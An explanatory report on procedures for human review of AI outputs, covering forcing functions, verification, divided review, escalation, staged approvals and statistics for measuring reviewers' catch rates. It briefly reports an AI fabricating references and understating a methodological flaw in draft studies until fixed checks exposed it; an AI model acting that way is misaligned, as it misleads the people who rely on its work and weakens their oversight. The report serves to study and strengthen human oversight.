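Cognitive forcing functions are prompts that make people think before they accept advice. *VArify* lists several, including delaying the answer, asking for the person's own judgment first, and asking about risks or alternatives. Experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021 are the usual reference. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, forcing people to engage with a task before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance but required more effort. *VArify* also notes that these prompts encourage reflection but don't show where the fault is. For example, a physician who must pause for ten seconds over a reply about stomach viruses still has to think of diabetes without help.

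Recording a judgment first does not guarantee that people use the advice well. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study recorded their judgments first, but still seldom switched when they were wrong and the AI was right. Everyone in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment also chose first, yet participants who doubted their financial skills switched to the AI's choice about 70% of the time. The step seems to protect people who trust their own answer, including some who shouldn't. It also lets the organisation compare the reviewer's first answer with the final one and see what the AI changed.

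Forming a complete judgment before seeing a drafted letter or report would mean writing the document. Reviewers could instead read the patient's message, note what the reply must ask or warn about, and only then open the draft. The note is meant to help them catch omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice in a finished draft. If each note takes 30 seconds, a queue of 200 letters takes an extra hour and 40 minutes, so an organisation might require notes only for messages that mention new symptoms or medication. It is reasonable to infer from the experiments on simpler decisions that this procedure would help, but it needs to be tested directly.

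Reviewers can also be shown the case for more than one answer. In the earlier of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, half of the 192 participants read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. Those who did got 73% right, against 69% for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. But they did clearly better on questions that the chatbot had originally answered wrong, and not visibly worse on the rest. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

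A less balanced version worked less well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed lay participants the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation for each, on questions where the AI was least confident. Participants' accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but they beat the AI alone by less than one question. Their accuracy rose 17 points on questions the AI got right and 5 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. They tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

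### Being told to verify

The simplest procedure is to tell reviewers to verify the AI's answer. But when freelancers in a study by Recchia and colleagues did so, they became more confident, on average, even in wrong answers. They gave a probability before and after their research, so their confidence rose while they were checking.

The researchers ran this experiment in two waves. In the first, they told freelancers who reached a conclusion early to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer. In the second, they dropped that instruction and paid $15 for each correct answer on most of the questions. Confidence in wrong answers rose even with the payment. Every freelancer did the research, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without an instruction to verify, but it shows that 20 minutes of sincere checking can leave a person more confident in a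 wrong answer.

Half of the freelancers received an AI-written list of research questions. The list made them slower to accept the AI's correct answers, but they moved towards its wrong answers just as far as the others did, so it added unnecessary doubt without helping them catch errors. Many of the questions were only about whether individual statements in the answer were true. It might be better to have reviewers write down what they would expect to find if the conclusion were false, and then look for it.

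### Dividing and passing on the work

If no single reviewer can judge a whole document, an organisation can divide the review. For the ibuprofen report, the manager would check the arithmetic, the dates and compliance with the company's rules, and the pharmacist would check the medical claims and the design of the trial. Each would sign only for the parts they checked. The pharmacist would still have to read the whole report to notice what is missing, so dividing the review saves less of the pharmacist's time than the number of medical claims suggests.

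Dividing a check into parts risks missing an error that none of the parts covers. Xu and colleagues found this when they had an AI split difficult questions into smaller ones and send the least certain ones to people. The method raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on factual questions that needed a search, but lowered it by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. It did not help with tasks that required people to spot deception. For example, the AI divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

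These were small groups of questions and lay participants, and an AI did the dividing, so the figures don't predict how well a manager and a pharmacist would do. But the gardening failure could easily happen again. Someone should be assigned to check whether the report's conclusion follows from its evidence, even after others have approved every part.

Escalation sends the whole document to someone better qualified. One possible trigger is the AI's lack of confidence. Xu and colleagues tested this on 952 questions, of which the AI alone got 68.9% right and lay people 49.9%. Sending people the questions on which the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Perfect routing would have raised accuracy much more, since people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. But the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong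 as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than a coin toss at indicating whether it was right. An AI that used the same signal to decide when to abstain would have the same difficulty.

The reviewer's own doubt is also an unreliable trigger for referral to an expert. A rule based on content, such as sending every letter that recommends a drug to a pharmacist, avoids both problems, and the expert time it requires is easy to work out in advance. If 15% of 200 daily letters meet the rule and each takes an expert ten minutes, the organisation needs five hours of expert time a day.

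### Approval at several stages

Most reviewers see only the finished product, when rejecting it wastes all the work behind it. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a system with earlier approvals. In 100 runs, an AI carried out a social science study alone, choosing the question, running the statistics and writing the paper. In another 100, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. The researcher approved the question and method before seeing the results, so an exciting finding could not make a weak method look better.

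Three experts, who did not know which system had produced each study, found critical failures in 72% of the runs without these controls and 16% of the runs with them. Fabrications, such as invented references, were the main failure in 21 runs without the controls and 3 with them.

Human approval explains only part of this. In another 80 runs, the researchers switched the fixed code and the human approvals on and off separately. The table shows the share of runs that failed, with 20 runs in each cell.

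| Data processing | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

With fixed code in place, seven runs in 20 failed without human approval and four in 20 failed with it, a difference that could be chance. Fixed code made a larger difference, whether or not a person approved the work. So some of the best protection against errors came from giving a task to fixed code instead of the AI, which left the reviewer less to check.

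The scoring also favoured the controlled system. If the researcher refused to approve a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted that run as a success. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad studies from being published, but a researcher who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. In 35% of the controlled runs, the method did not meet the experts' standard for establishing cause and effect, yet only 16% of runs counted as failures. At least 19 of the 100 runs therefore had a weak method but were not counted as failures, presumably because the researcher had stopped them. To judge the approvals, readers would also need to know how many sound studies the researcher refused and how long each decision took.

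One run shows the controls working together. The AI proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with people in cities. A standard test in the fixed code showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began. The AI understated this problem in early drafts, but it was treated as more serious in later rounds of criticism, and the researcher refused publication. The test helped the researcher find the flaw by recording it in a form the AI could not reword.

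### Loosening approval as the record grows

Reviewing every output indefinitely is expensive, and reviewers' attention fades as errors become rare. An alternative is to require human approval of every output at first and relax the requirement if the AI does well. For example, if an AI prescribes acne creams from a short list, a physician might approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

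If a physician finds no errors in a series of AI-generated prescriptions, that is weaker evidence of a low error rate when the physician misses some errors. If the AI were wrong 3% of the time, the chance of no errors in 100 prescriptions would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a physician who catches every error finds none in 100 prescriptions, that is good evidence that the error rate is below 3%. If the physician catches 60% of errors, the same result only supports a rate below about 5%. After 500 prescriptions with no errors found, the limits are 0.6% with perfect checking and 1% with a catch rate of 60%. Inattentive physicians are the most likely to report no errors, so an organisation should measure the catch rate before it relaxes approval.

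The later stages also detect problems slowly. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, and a software update raises its error rate to 1%. A physician who samples 20 a week and catches 60% of the errors in them will take nearly nine weeks, on average, to find the first one. The AI will have issued about 18 wrong prescriptions by then. That may be tolerable for acne creams, where a mistake is usually easy to reverse, but not for chemotherapy. The process should return to an earlier stage when there is a new version of the model or a different group of patients, because the old record no longer describes what the AI is doing.

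### Measuring a reviewer

To find out whether any of these remedies works for its own reviewers, an organisation needs estimates of q and f. For a rate expected to be about r, the number of items needed to estimate it to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × r(1−r) / m²

If q is about 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points is good enough, the organisation needs 93 known errors. If f is about 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, it needs 1,522 correct outputs.

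Measuring f takes less work than that number suggests. Suppose the reviewer handles 1,600 ordinary outputs, of which 80 are wrong, and corrects 48 of the errors but spoils 15 correct outputs. An independent expert needs to check only the 63 substantive changes, because only those can contain a false correction, and finds that 15 of the originals were right. The total number of correct outputs is still unknown, so the expert divides 15 by all 1,600 and gets 0.94%, close to the true 0.99%.

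The catch rate is harder to measure because the missed errors are among the 1,537 outputs the reviewer left alone. An expert would have to read about 480 of these to find ten missed errors. Seeding the outputs with known errors is usually easier, and the organisation can also pay for catches. If the reviewer catches 56 of 93 seeded errors, the catch rate, q, is about 60%, with a range of roughly 50% to 70%.

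The same numbers can be used to estimate the AI's error rate. The reviewer caught 48 real errors in 1,600 outputs, or 3%. If that is 60% of all the errors, the AI's error rate is 3%/0.6, or 5%. Allowing for the uncertainty in q, it is between about 4.3% and 6%. The break-even error rate for this reviewer is about 1.6%, and only 2.9% even with the least favourable values (q at 50% and f at 1.5%), so review is reducing errors here. If a better model brought the error rate down to 2%, the organisation would need a larger sample to tell whether review still reduced errors.

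The calculation assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Seeding only typing mistakes would overstate both q and the AI's accuracy. Since reviewers catch some types of error far more often than others, the organisation needs about 93 seeds for each type it wants to measure separately, including omissions. It should also spread the seeds across the working day, so that some arrive when reviewers are tired.

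Too many seeds can distort the catch rate they are meant to measure, because people find more errors when errors are common. Adding 93 seeds to a queue of 1,600 raises the share of outputs that contain an error from 5% to about 10%. Keeping seeds to 1% of the queue would affect reviewers less, but reviewing 93 seeds would then require a queue of 9,300 items. At 200 items a day, that would take one reviewer more than nine weeks, or a team of five with pooled results about two weeks. Pooling hides differences between reviewers, but small individual samples are nearly useless for ranking them, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 seeds could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 81%.

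Where seeding errors is too risky, two reviewers can check the same outputs without seeing each other's work. If the second reviewer finds 40 errors and the first found 24 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 60%. This estimate tends to be too high because both reviewers find the obvious errors, and an omission that neither notices isn't counted.

Comparing two procedures takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, an organisation needs about 150 seeded errors under each procedure. It should assign outputs to the procedures at random. It should also compare the false corrections, because a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every seeded error.
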